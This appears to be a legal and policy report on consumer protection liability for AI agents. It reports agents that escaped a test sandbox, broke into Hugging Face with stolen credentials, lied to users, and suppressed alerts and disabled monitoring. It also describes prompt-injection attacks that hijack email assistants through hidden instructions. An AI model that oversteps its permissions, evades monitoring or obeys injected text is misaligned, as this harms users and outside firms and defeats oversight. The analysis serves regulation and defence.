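These results probably overstate the danger to a finished product, because the researchers had turned off Google's protections outside the model and the attacks had harmless goals, which the model was less likely to treat as suspicious. In a smaller test with those protections on, their attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash, an older model, in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, and an existing attack tool succeeded in 2.

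### What "reasonable" can mean for a known risk

A company selling an email assistant in 2026 could not plausibly call prompt injection unforeseeable. The unfairness test weighs the harm a safeguard would prevent against its cost, so the company has a duty to adopt safeguards that are worth their cost, but it is not liable merely because some risk remains.

Regulators could apply the reasoning of the credential stuffing cases to AI agents. No company can stop its customers from reusing passwords, but the states still faulted 23andMe for weak defenses against stolen ones. Similarly, a regulator could accept that a malicious email will sometimes fool the assistant and still expect the seller to keep a fooled assistant from emptying a bank account. Technical research supports this approach. Kurakin and colleagues advise against relying on a hardened model alone, and Chen and colleagues found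 that protective instructions to the model were not enough without controls outside it.

Regulators could also argue that some functions are too dangerous to sell for now. Leaving out a feature counts as a safeguard under the test, but everything users lose without the feature counts against doing so. For an assistant that reads email from strangers, removing the ability to make payments might be excessive if a spending limit would be enough.

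Users can't do much to protect themselves. They typically see only the agent's final reply, and the competition showed that a hijacked agent can do harm and then give an ordinary answer.

Yao proposes a more definite rule, the "Reasonable Agent Standard." It sets four duties for developers:

- **Confirmation.** Before any act that is irreversible, financially material, legally consequential or likely to affect third parties, the agent must describe it and get the user's approval.
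- **Openness about uncertainty.** The agent must show its sources and its level of confidence when a user might rely on its advice for an important decision.
- **Checks along the way.** The agent must periodically verify that it is still pursuing the user's goal, especially during long tasks or in sensitive areas.
- **Tamper-evident logs.** The company that controls the logging must keep records of instructions, actions and approvals. If they are missing, a court may hold that against it.

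A court could apply this standard without judging the quality of an AI model, because it would only have to decide whether the agent asked before committing Heyneman to the sponsorship. That would answer much of Judge Tjoflat's complaint about orders that tell a company only to be reasonable. The standard also resembles the clause requiring Illusory to be able to pause systems that make irrevocable transfers. Yao notes that coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already ask for approval before technically risky steps, but that they may not ask before legally important ones, such as a large payment.

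The standard is a scholar's nonbinding proposal for private lawsuits, and it does not specify how much money is "financially material". Users who see too many confirmation prompts may approve them without reading. A hijacked model might also describe a fraudulent payment as a hotel deposit, so the confirmation screen would have to take the payee and amount directly from the payment request instead of letting the model describe the payment.

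### A confirmation step in figures

The unfairness test can show whether the seller of the email assistant should have to add a confirmation step. The figures here are invented. Suppose the assistant has 200,000 users and each year 1 in 200 of them loses $400 to a wrongful payment. A confirmation step would cut the chance to 1 in 1,000.

(1/200 − 1/1,000) × 200,000 × $400 = $320,000

The step reduces the number of users who lose money each year from 1,000 to 200, which avoids $320,000 in yearly harm. Omitting the step fails the test if the step costs less than that.

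The prompt injection tests account for only part of the 1 in 200 figure, because an attacker has to target the user, the attack has to work, and the money has to go through. If 1 user in 20 faced a serious attempt and 1 attempt in 10 succeeded, the result would be 1 in 200. The measurements above don't cover how often attackers target real users, so the FTC would need complaints, refund records or the company's own logs.

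The FTC would have a good argument that the practice as a whole is likely to cause substantial injury, even though the risk to each person is only 1 in 200. Because 200,000 people face that risk, it is nearly certain that hundreds of them will lose money every year. In the LabMD case, where the Eleventh Circuit was troubled by whether a low risk could make injury "likely", only one file was exposed, and thieves might never have found it.

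Suppose the confirmation step costs $60,000 a year to build and run, each confirmation takes a user ten seconds, and users' time is worth $20 an hour. The total cost then depends on how many purchases need confirming.

| Confirmations per user per year | Cost of users' time | Total cost | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $133,000 | $193,000 | $320,000 |
| 24 | $267,000 | $327,000 | $320,000 |
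| 50 | $556,000 | $616,000 | $320,000 |

The result depends on the number of confirmations. At one a month, the seller should add the step. At about two a month, the costs and benefits are roughly equal, and at one a week the step costs almost twice what it saves. The company could tell from its records how often people buy through the assistant, but economists could disagree about the value of ten seconds of their time.

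A company that won this argument at 50 purchases a year could still lose the case, because the FTC could propose a cheaper version. Suppose the assistant asked only about large payments and unfamiliar payees, a total of six purchases a year, and this prevented three-quarters of the losses that the full step would. The cost would fall to about $127,000 and the avoided harm to $240,000. The company would then have to explain why it had not adopted the narrower step.

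Other assumptions could also change the outcome. If banks refunded more than about 40% of the losses, the remaining harm to users would be too small to justify even the monthly step. If users approved payments without reading them, so that the step only halved the original risk, it would prevent $200,000 of harm, barely more than it cost.

### Official and expert guidance

Guidance on agents could help regulators with the parts of this calculation that depend on expert judgment, but the federal guidance is voluntary and unfinished. In December 2025 NIST published a draft profile that applies its cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defense and countering attacks that use AI. Baker Botts reports that the drafters acknowledged gaps on agents, especially where several agents coordinate and delegate work to one another. NIST has also asked the public for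 views on the security of AI agents. CAISI, its AI standards center, has a more practical resource in the full set of attack data from the Gray Swan study, which three of its staff co-wrote. The data could help the center design tests.

The most specific lists come from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. It ranks prompt injection first among the risks for language model applications. In December 2025 it added a list for agents, which includes the abuse of identity and access rights. For example, an agent with poorly limited permissions may use a stored login for something outside its task.

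In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators revised their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. Guda and colleagues point out that the revised guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because such systems "are novel and rapidly evolving".

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, could help spread warnings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, recommends that Congress secure CISA's long-term authority so that companies can have a center for sharing information about AI threats. Such warnings would also make it harder for a company to say it had not known of an attack.

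A regulator could cite the guidance as proof that a company had notice, as the Third Circuit did with the FTC's 2007 guide in Wyndham's case. OWASP's lists suit this use because they are public and specific about the danger. A state attorney general could treat a list as a minimum standard, as Harris did in California with the CIS Controls. A legislature could reward companies that follow the guidance, as Ohio does with a legal defense that already covers NIST's cybersecurity framework. The draft AI profile builds on that framework, but it is not clear that following the profile would qualify a company for the defense.

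Such guidance identifies risks but is less useful for deciding how much protection is enough. A company cannot use OWASP's ranking to determine whether an assistant that attackers fool in 6 of 80 tests is fit to sell. Trout and colleagues propose detailed private standards that outside auditors can check, and want government to recognize the effective ones in regulatory guidance. They cite the precedent of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to address electrical hazards. The lead author works for a company that insures AI and so stands to gain from the proposal. Trout and colleagues also estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, which would make any detailed standard hard to keep current.

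### Do vague duties discourage investment in security?

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argued in comments to NIST that unclear law makes companies spend less on monitoring their agents. A company that records too little of what its agent does may miss an attack, but recording everything may violate privacy or wiretapping laws. When a company can't predict which records are lawful, each one costs more in legal advice and possible lawsuits, so it keeps fewer. ICLE expects small firms to cut back the most.

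According to ICLE, the FTC adds to this uncertainty. It accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards, which implies a duty to monitor such systems. It also ordered Drizly to delete data it no longer needed, which implies that keeping extensive logs is risky. ICLE overstates the first point by treating the Rite Aid case as a rule, when it ended in a settlement. Still, monitoring an agent conflicts with limiting stored data when the agent's logs contain other people's emails. A hospital that wants to catch prompt injection in an agent handling insurance claims has to record text that may include patients' diagnoses.

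The evidence that this uncertainty reduces security spending is indirect. ICLE relies on economic models of security spending and on studies of other kinds of investment. One of those studies found that greater uncertainty roughly halves firms' first-year investment response to new demand. ICLE gives no figures on what companies spend to secure agents. Vague duties may also lead a cautious company to spend more than a clear rule would require, because it cannot tell where its liability ends.

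ICLE would keep a flexible standard. It praises trade secret law, which protects only companies that take "reasonable measures" to keep their secrets, because courts and lawyers have spent decades working out what those words require. For agents, it wants NIST to sort logs by how much they reveal and to say which are necessary for security. The seller of the email assistant could then record that the assistant paid a certain hotel $380, along with the time and the user's instruction, without keeping a copy of the inbox.

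## Who is responsible when several companies stand behind one agent?

No consumer protection statute specifies which company is responsible when an agent built by several companies fails. Regulators have generally held each company responsible for what it controlled and what it promised. For the email assistant, that means examining up to four parties, though one company often fills two or three of the roles.

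### Who controls what

| Party | What it controls | A failure it would have to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How well the model resists hidden instructions; which test results it publishes | Selling an update that attackers can hijack more easily, without telling the firms that build on it |
| Maker of the agent software | Which tools the model can use, where passwords sit, when the assistant asks first, what it logs | Letting the text of an email decide where a payment goes |
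| Deployer | Which functions customers get, the default spending limit, the advertising | Advertising that the assistant never spends without asking, with the confirmation step switched off |
| User | Which accounts to connect, the instructions, the approvals | Approving a $900 room after seeing the price |

An email might contain an instruction, in white text the user never sees, to forward the user's bank statements. The developer could have trained the model to follow such instructions less often, but no developer has reduced the rate to zero. The software maker could have stopped the assistant from sending attachments to an address the user had never written to, which works even when the model follows the hidden instruction. The deployer could have left out the forwarding feature. Under the cost-benefit test, the strongest case is therefore probably against whichever company set the assistant's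 permissions, even though the model failed.

The services an agent connects to also have some control. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe limiting an agent's authority through APIs, the interfaces that one company's software uses to send requests to another's. For example, a hotel chain could accept only refundable bookings through its API, which would limit the damage without the chain having to know anything about the model.

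Desai and Riedl also consider whether the law governing human agents should apply to software. In the common law of agency, a person (the principal) agrees that someone else may act on their behalf, and the agent's acts can then bind the principal in dealings with third parties. Treating the user as principal and the assistant as agent would put most of the burden on the user. Desai and Riedl think applying agency law directly is a mistake, because the incentives and penalties that discipline a person have no effect on software. They instead use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, and find that one item, the duty of loyalty, is missing from current engineering practice. A human travel agent who secretly favored hotels that paid a commission would breach this duty.

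A regulator can skip the question of who the principal is, because Section 5 and the UDAP laws concern a company's own practices.

### Firms and their vendors

The October 2026 settlement with Boston Children's Health Physicians closely resembles the case of a deployer whose supplier fails. New York and Connecticut faulted the medical group for its own lapses, such as having no program for assessing its security vendor, and left the vendor responsible for its own systems. By the same reasoning, a deployer would be at fault if it never looked at the model's published attack results or never asked whether the software maker tests its product against hostile emails. It would not be at fault merely because the model was fooled.

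Illuminate Education was a vendor to schools, but the FTC and three states still brought cases directly against it. The FTC's case rested partly on what Illuminate had told the schools. A developer that sells its model only to other businesses is in much the same position, and regulators can use what it tells those businesses about safety against it.

Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* advises companies that deploy AI to vet their vendors and divide responsibility by contract. Such a contract settles which company reimburses which, but it does not bind a regulator or a customer who never signed it.

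Vetting is also harder for some deployers than others. A dentist who gives an AI assistant access to the practice's inbox cannot audit a leading AI model or negotiate its terms. Under the unfairness test, the cost of a safeguard counts, so a check that a bank could easily afford may be unreasonable to demand of the dentist. The developer and the software maker can spread that cost over all their customers, so a regulator has good reason to hold them responsible first.

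### Rytr and the liability of toolmakers

A company that gives others the means to deceive consumers can itself violate Section 5, under what the FTC and the courts call "means and instrumentalities" liability. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* explains that the agency typically pairs such a charge with an actual deception by someone. The FTC did not do so in its 2024 case against the AI writing service Rytr.

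Rytr's "Testimonial & Review" option wrote customer reviews from keywords and a tone chosen by the subscriber. FTC investigators tried it and relied on what it produced. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, some within a single month, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. The FTC majority concluded that a tool that wrote genuine-sounding reviews from so little input had "no or de minimis legitimate use". It added an unfairness count, on the theory that the service was likely to "pollute the marketplace with a glut of fake reviews", as quoted in Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*. The settlement banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews.

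The case was the only one of the five the agency announced together that split the commissioners, who voted 3–2 on party lines. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak objected that the complaint did not allege that anyone had posted a single fake review. They also pointed out that an honest customer might want help writing up a real experience. Ferguson wrote that the majority's theory would also make the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones guilty.

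His view prevailed in December 2025. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which courts and the agency have accepted the theory. The first is when a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, but Rytr had written none. The second is when a product is inherently deceptive, but the FTC had conceded in its complaint that Rytr's tool could produce an editable first draft of a review. The third is when a supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a buyer will use the product to break the law. The FTC came closest to showing this with its evidence of bulk use, but it never alleged that Rytr knew what users did with the reviews. The unfairness count failed because the complaint showed no likely injury and offered no evidence that harm outweighed the tool's benefits.

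The objection about missing facts is strong, and Kelley Drye had noticed the same gap in 2024. The majority had a reasonable answer on knowledge, since nobody writes thousands of honest reviews of their own purchases in a month. In a better complaint, it could have argued that such volumes gave Rytr reason to know, but it would also have had to show that the reviews reached the public.

The way the FTC set the order aside also limits the decision's value as a precedent. The agency was reviewing past orders that might burden AI innovation, as the White House's AI Action Plan required. Two commissioners voted, including Ferguson. Rytr consented, so nobody argued for keeping the order. A later commission could return to the 2024 theory without overcoming a court ruling.

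For agents, the theory that survives depends on what the supplier knows. A general-purpose model plainly has honest uses, but if a deployer uses a sales agent to lie to buyers and complaints about it reach the developer, the developer would take a risk by continuing to supply the model. The theory does not fit weak security well. When a stranger's email makes an assistant forward bank statements, the assistant's seller has not equipped a customer to deceive anyone, so a regulator would have to charge unfairness directly against the company whose safeguards fell short.

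### When the user clicked "allow"

A company facing that unfairness charge will argue that the user could have avoided the loss because they connected the card, approved the access and saw a warning. Ferguson's remark that an agent is a tool for which its user is responsible supports this defense. The strength of the defense depends on what the user actually approved.

If the assistant shows the hotel, the date and the $900 price, and the user taps yes, the user could have avoided overpaying. That is a defense, but it fails if the screen misdescribed the payment.

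A user who lets an assistant charge a card for hotels during setup has not agreed to send money to a thief, just as Wyndham's guests did not agree to fraud by handing over their cards. If the seller offers only all-or-nothing access, the user can avoid the risk only by giving up the product, which the law probably does not require.

Warnings vary just as much in how useful they are. A notice at setup that the assistant can make mistakes does not help the user identify the one dangerous email among 60. A warning before a payment goes out that a particular email contains an instruction to change the payee gives the user a chance to stop it. The seller's position would be strongest if its records showed that the user had knowingly switched off a spending limit.

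Law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher argue in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* that false advertising law and mandatory disclosures assume a person is deliberating at some point in the transaction. People buy agents to avoid that deliberation, so a company that advertises an assistant that shops while its owner sleeps can't easily argue that the owner should have been watching. The professors' proposed remedies, which include standardized disclosures and an "off button", would help more with biased recommendations than with a hijacking the user cannot see.

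### Permission from the user, permission from the site

A user may also approve an agent that a website's owner does not want there, which is the dispute in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an optional Assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to use an identifying label (a user-agent string) that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant.

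Amazon's lawyer then demanded that Perplexity stop its agents from entering the store covertly (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Perplexity replied in a blog post titled "Bullying is not innovation". According to Search Engine Journal, Perplexity's position was that an agent inherits its user's permissions.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. In March 2026 the trial court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during the case. The court found that Perplexity's access was probably unauthorized because Amazon had refused it, even if Amazon's customers had allowed it.

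The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction on August 4. The judges concluded that only a person can "access" a computer under the statute. They considered the Assistant a tool, so in their view the user accessed Amazon's site. The court did not rule that the customer's permission outranks Amazon's.

The answer depended on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. The browser runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. By contrast, in an earlier case that Amazon relied on, the company Power Ventures had caused messages to go out on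 Facebook from its own systems.

The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Judge Milan Smith added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns clients against reading too much into this. The court assessed only Amazon's chances of winning under the two hacking laws. It left contract and tort claims open, and suggested that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers talk to the website directly. An email assistant that runs in the deployer's data center and contacts the hotel's site from there would lack Perplexity's best argument,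 so two assistants that look identical to a user could leave different parties responsible.

Amazon asked for a rehearing. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reported that a software industry association supported the request, saying the ruling created "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for what its agent does. The court denied the request on September 10.

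On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The allegation is unproven but could matter a great deal, because the ruling depended on what the judges understood those servers to do.

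Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Muse users who tried to shop there saw a message stating that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' logins. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details.

The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves. A user who taps "allow" may be breaking a site's terms without knowing it, while the agent's maker has the site's written refusal on file. A regulator could call the maker's failure to tell the user a deceptive omission and cite the refusal as evidence of what the company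 knew.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), signed into law on October 13, 2025, removes one defense for companies whose AI allegedly caused harm. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The law responds to a concern described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025). Learning systems can behave in ways their makers did not foresee, so courts that look for foreseeable harm and a blameworthy person may struggle to find either. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) mentions errors caused by adversarial inputs, which include prompt injection.

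Defendants still have substantial defenses. Under the operative text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316* (2025), a defendant can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of others. Suppose a hijacked assistant sends $4,000 to a thief. The deployer could argue that the thief would have taken the money anyway because he already had the user's bank login, or that nobody had seen that kind of attack before. It could also blame the software maker for a bad default, or the user for ignoring a specific warning. If a jury put 20% of the fault on the user, the award would fall to $3,200.

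The banned argument and the permitted ones may be hard to tell apart in practice. A company cannot argue that an agent "acted on its own", but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Courts will probably want evidence for that, such as test results and incident records, rather than general remarks about how AI behaves. A company would find it hard to argue that prompt injection was unforeseeable, since the whole industry knows about it. The argument might be stronger the first time an assistant cancels a client meeting to free a date than the tenth time.

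Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) reaches a similar view of criminal cases under the federal hacking law. Prosecutors would struggle to prove intent where an agent does something neither its developer nor its operator could reasonably have anticipated. Intent would be easier to prove if the operator had ignored earlier warnings, disabled safety controls or knowingly granted excessive permissions.

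The law creates no new duty, so a plaintiff must still show that the company did something wrong. It covers lawsuits over harm to "the plaintiff", so it is unclear how it applies when the state attorney general sues for penalties on the public's behalf. It does not govern the FTC's federal cases, where the barred argument would be of little use because the FTC does not have to prove that a company meant harm.

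### Agents with no company behind them

Some agents are open-source programs that volunteers publish for free. The user downloads one, runs it on a home computer, connects it to a model and gives it passwords. That user is also the deployer, and no seller has promised anything about the agent.

Consumer protection law is hard to apply in this case. Section 5 covers practices in commerce, and a hobbyist who gives code away may not be engaged in commerce. Even if a regulator won, the hobbyist would have no revenue from the code to pay refunds and no organization to run a ten-year security program. The argument that the user could have avoided the loss is also strongest here because the user chose every permission, although few users could judge what they were permitting.

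Regulators could look at the businesses around the program. One company may sell access to the model, another may host the agent for a monthly fee, and a third may run the marketplace for add-on skills. Each would answer for its own practices, as GoDaddy did for the servers it maintained. If the model is also free to download and runs on the user's own machine, there may be no such business. Protection may also be weaker, since the open-weight models did far worse than Google's best model in the Google DeepMind tests.

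A business that uses a free AI agent to serve its customers gets no such leeway. It is the deployer, and California's law covers it whether it modified the program or merely used it. Because it has no vendor, it has to test and update the software itself and pay the full cost of any settlement.

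## What have regulators done about AI agent incidents so far?

Most of what regulators have done about AI agents stems from a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. By late November, the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, California and at least eight other states were suing OpenAI, and Arizona had opened a criminal investigation. No court has ruled on whether any company broke the law.

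The security claims in these actions center on developers' own agents, many of them experimental. Regulators have not yet based a case on a malicious email hijacking a consumer's assistant, although researchers have measured that failure in far more detail.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a sandbox meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got past the controls. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that, by OpenAI's account, the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. According to the California lawsuit, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents.

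Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They were pursuing a goal OpenAI had given them, and nobody had hijacked them, but they used methods OpenAI had not authorized and harmed an outsider.

The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, where they accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face said the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, hosted applications or software packages. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, its products or its service, presumably referring to its own customers, since the five datasets belonged to Hugging Face customers.

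Hugging Face disclosed the incident first, on July 16. It said it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had replaced the affected credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

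Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A lack of malicious intent might matter to a prosecutor, but it would not be a defense to a charge under Section 5.

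On July 28 OpenAI disclosed that its models had also compromised accounts on other companies' platforms while trying to get into Hugging Face, according to a July 31 letter from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). By July 29 Hugging Face had published a 23-page report with contributions from OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). By then OpenAI had added only seven bullet points to its first announcement and said more would follow. OpenAI published its own report on August 26, six weeks after Hugging Face's first disclosure.

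According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. This account may hurt OpenAI most because, if true, it means the company missed hundreds of its own agents attacking another firm. Outsiders had also told GoDaddy and Nomad about attacks, and the FTC faulted the monitoring at both companies.

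### The enforcement record

| Date (2026) | Who acted | Action | Immediate effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | 15 state attorneys general | Letter to OpenAI | None, although it puts the company on notice to keep evidence |
| August | Alabama | Subpoena to OpenAI | Must produce what the subpoena covers or contest it |
| September 30 | California | Subpoena to OpenAI | Same |
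| September 30 | FTC | Confirms an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic | None by itself |
| October 14 | Seven states, with an eighth also suing | Lawsuits against OpenAI | Must answer in court |
| By October 15 | FTC | Confirms subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Must produce documents or object |
| Late October | FTC | Demands testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies | Must testify or object |
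| November 16 | California | Lawsuit against OpenAI | Must answer in court |
| November 18 | Arizona | Announces a criminal investigation of OpenAI and unnamed companies | None by itself |

### August: a letter and a subpoena

Members of Congress reacted before the states did. In their July 31 letter, the House committee's Democrats, who had no power to enforce consumer protection law, questioned how rigorously OpenAI secured and monitored its test environments.

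Fifteen attorneys general then wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Mack (2026) reported the letter on August 3 in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* and identified the signers as Republicans. They came from Alabama, Alaska, Florida, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Texas and Utah.

The letter told OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and communications, and to prevent retaliation against employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct. It also called on the company to stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that it could test safely. This demand goes further than most data security settlements, which let a company carry on while it adds safeguards, but a letter cannot compel a company to stop.

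The attorneys general said only that OpenAI may have violated state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy. They also seem to have been unsure how to describe what happened. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. But in both companies' accounts, the agents escaped from an internal test, and OpenAI had not released the model to anyone. The states would have to get this right in a complaint, since consumer protection law may not cover internal tests.

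Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, went further that month and served OpenAI with a subpoena.

OpenAI's fullest public response in August was its report on the incident. The company said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. These changes address the weaknesses raised in the letter, but they are meant to make the tests safer rather than end them.

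### September and October: subpoenas and testimony

On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing cases in which its models misbehave. The company said it would lean toward openness "even when significance is uncertain," according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026).

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident that month. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). His office said it was also monitoring whether the rest of the AI industry was complying with California law.

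The FTC confirmed its own inquiry the same day. The inquiry had begun over the summer and, when it became public, covered both Anthropic and OpenAI. Two weeks later, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed both companies for information on possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

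Such documents could support either an unfairness charge or a deception charge.

Later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC has not charged either company, and such an inquiry can end without a case.

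### The coordinated state suits

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the total at eight or more. Iowa appears to be the eighth, since its attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company in a statement of hurting children and "lying to Iowans." All the suits rely on state consumer protection laws.

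Much of what the states allege concerns ChatGPT's conversations with its users, a familiar subject for consumer protection law, and has nothing to do with agents. They say it gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others, and feigns compassion while preying on teenagers and vulnerable adults. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities.

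The security claims concern what the states call rogue AI models, or "cyberhacking agents" in one complaint. The states allege that these models hacked into other companies, lied to human users and wrote themselves new instructions. They also allege that the danger to the public was foreseeable and that OpenAI undermined safety in pursuit of profit. In its complaint, Idaho cites "disturbing cyberattacks" and warns of a threat of civilizational collapse.

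The states connect the two sets of claims through deception, alleging that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child might care about that testing, so the claim involves consumers even where the agents' victims were other companies. But it addresses the break-in only indirectly, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, not the product parents were choosing.

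Combining the claims may also affect how the suits end. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, which resolved claims by nearly every state and required stronger protections for children. If the OpenAI suits settle in a similar way, the terms may deal mainly with teenagers, and the agent claims could end without a judge examining them.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It had introduced a version for teenagers in August, so the states' allegations may predate that version, although the states doubt that the current product is much safer. OpenAI said of the agents that it was reviewing what it calls misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident.

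Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June, accusing the company of releasing a product it knew could harm consumers. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, calls the suit similar to California's, but Uthmeier filed it before the Hugging Face intrusion.

### California's complaint

California's suit, filed on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court, is the most detailed government case about AI agents so far. It names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and allows for others to be added. Unlike the October suits, it focuses on how OpenAI develops and tests its models.

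The state makes two legal claims:

- **Unfair competition.** The state says that OpenAI's testing and its statements about safety both violated the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair and fraudulent practices as well as unlawful ones.
- **Public nuisance.** This claim covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. The state says that OpenAI's practices endanger anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet.

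The nuisance claim does not require anyone to have bought anything from OpenAI, which suits a case whose main victim was an outsider. The state argues in its announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

The state's central factual allegation is that the attack was foreseeable. It says OpenAI knew its models could find new flaws in computer networks and often took destructive or deceptive steps to complete a task. OpenAI gave its public models safeguards against this but, according to the state, deliberately removed or left out those protections in testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI's sandbox was flawed and that, in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing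 other companies' resources.

These allegations resemble the FTC's case against Nomad, whose engineers had warned of poor testing before thieves emptied the bridge. Removing safeguards is not necessarily careless, because testing what a model can do may require it. But if OpenAI removed the protections inside the model, it had more reason to secure the sandbox around it.

The state also alleges deception. OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments strong enough to contain them, but California says the company did not follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also cites OpenAI's later disclosures. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research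 finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. These disclosures are weak evidence of what OpenAI knew in July, but they would better support the state's argument that the danger continues and that a judge should order changes.

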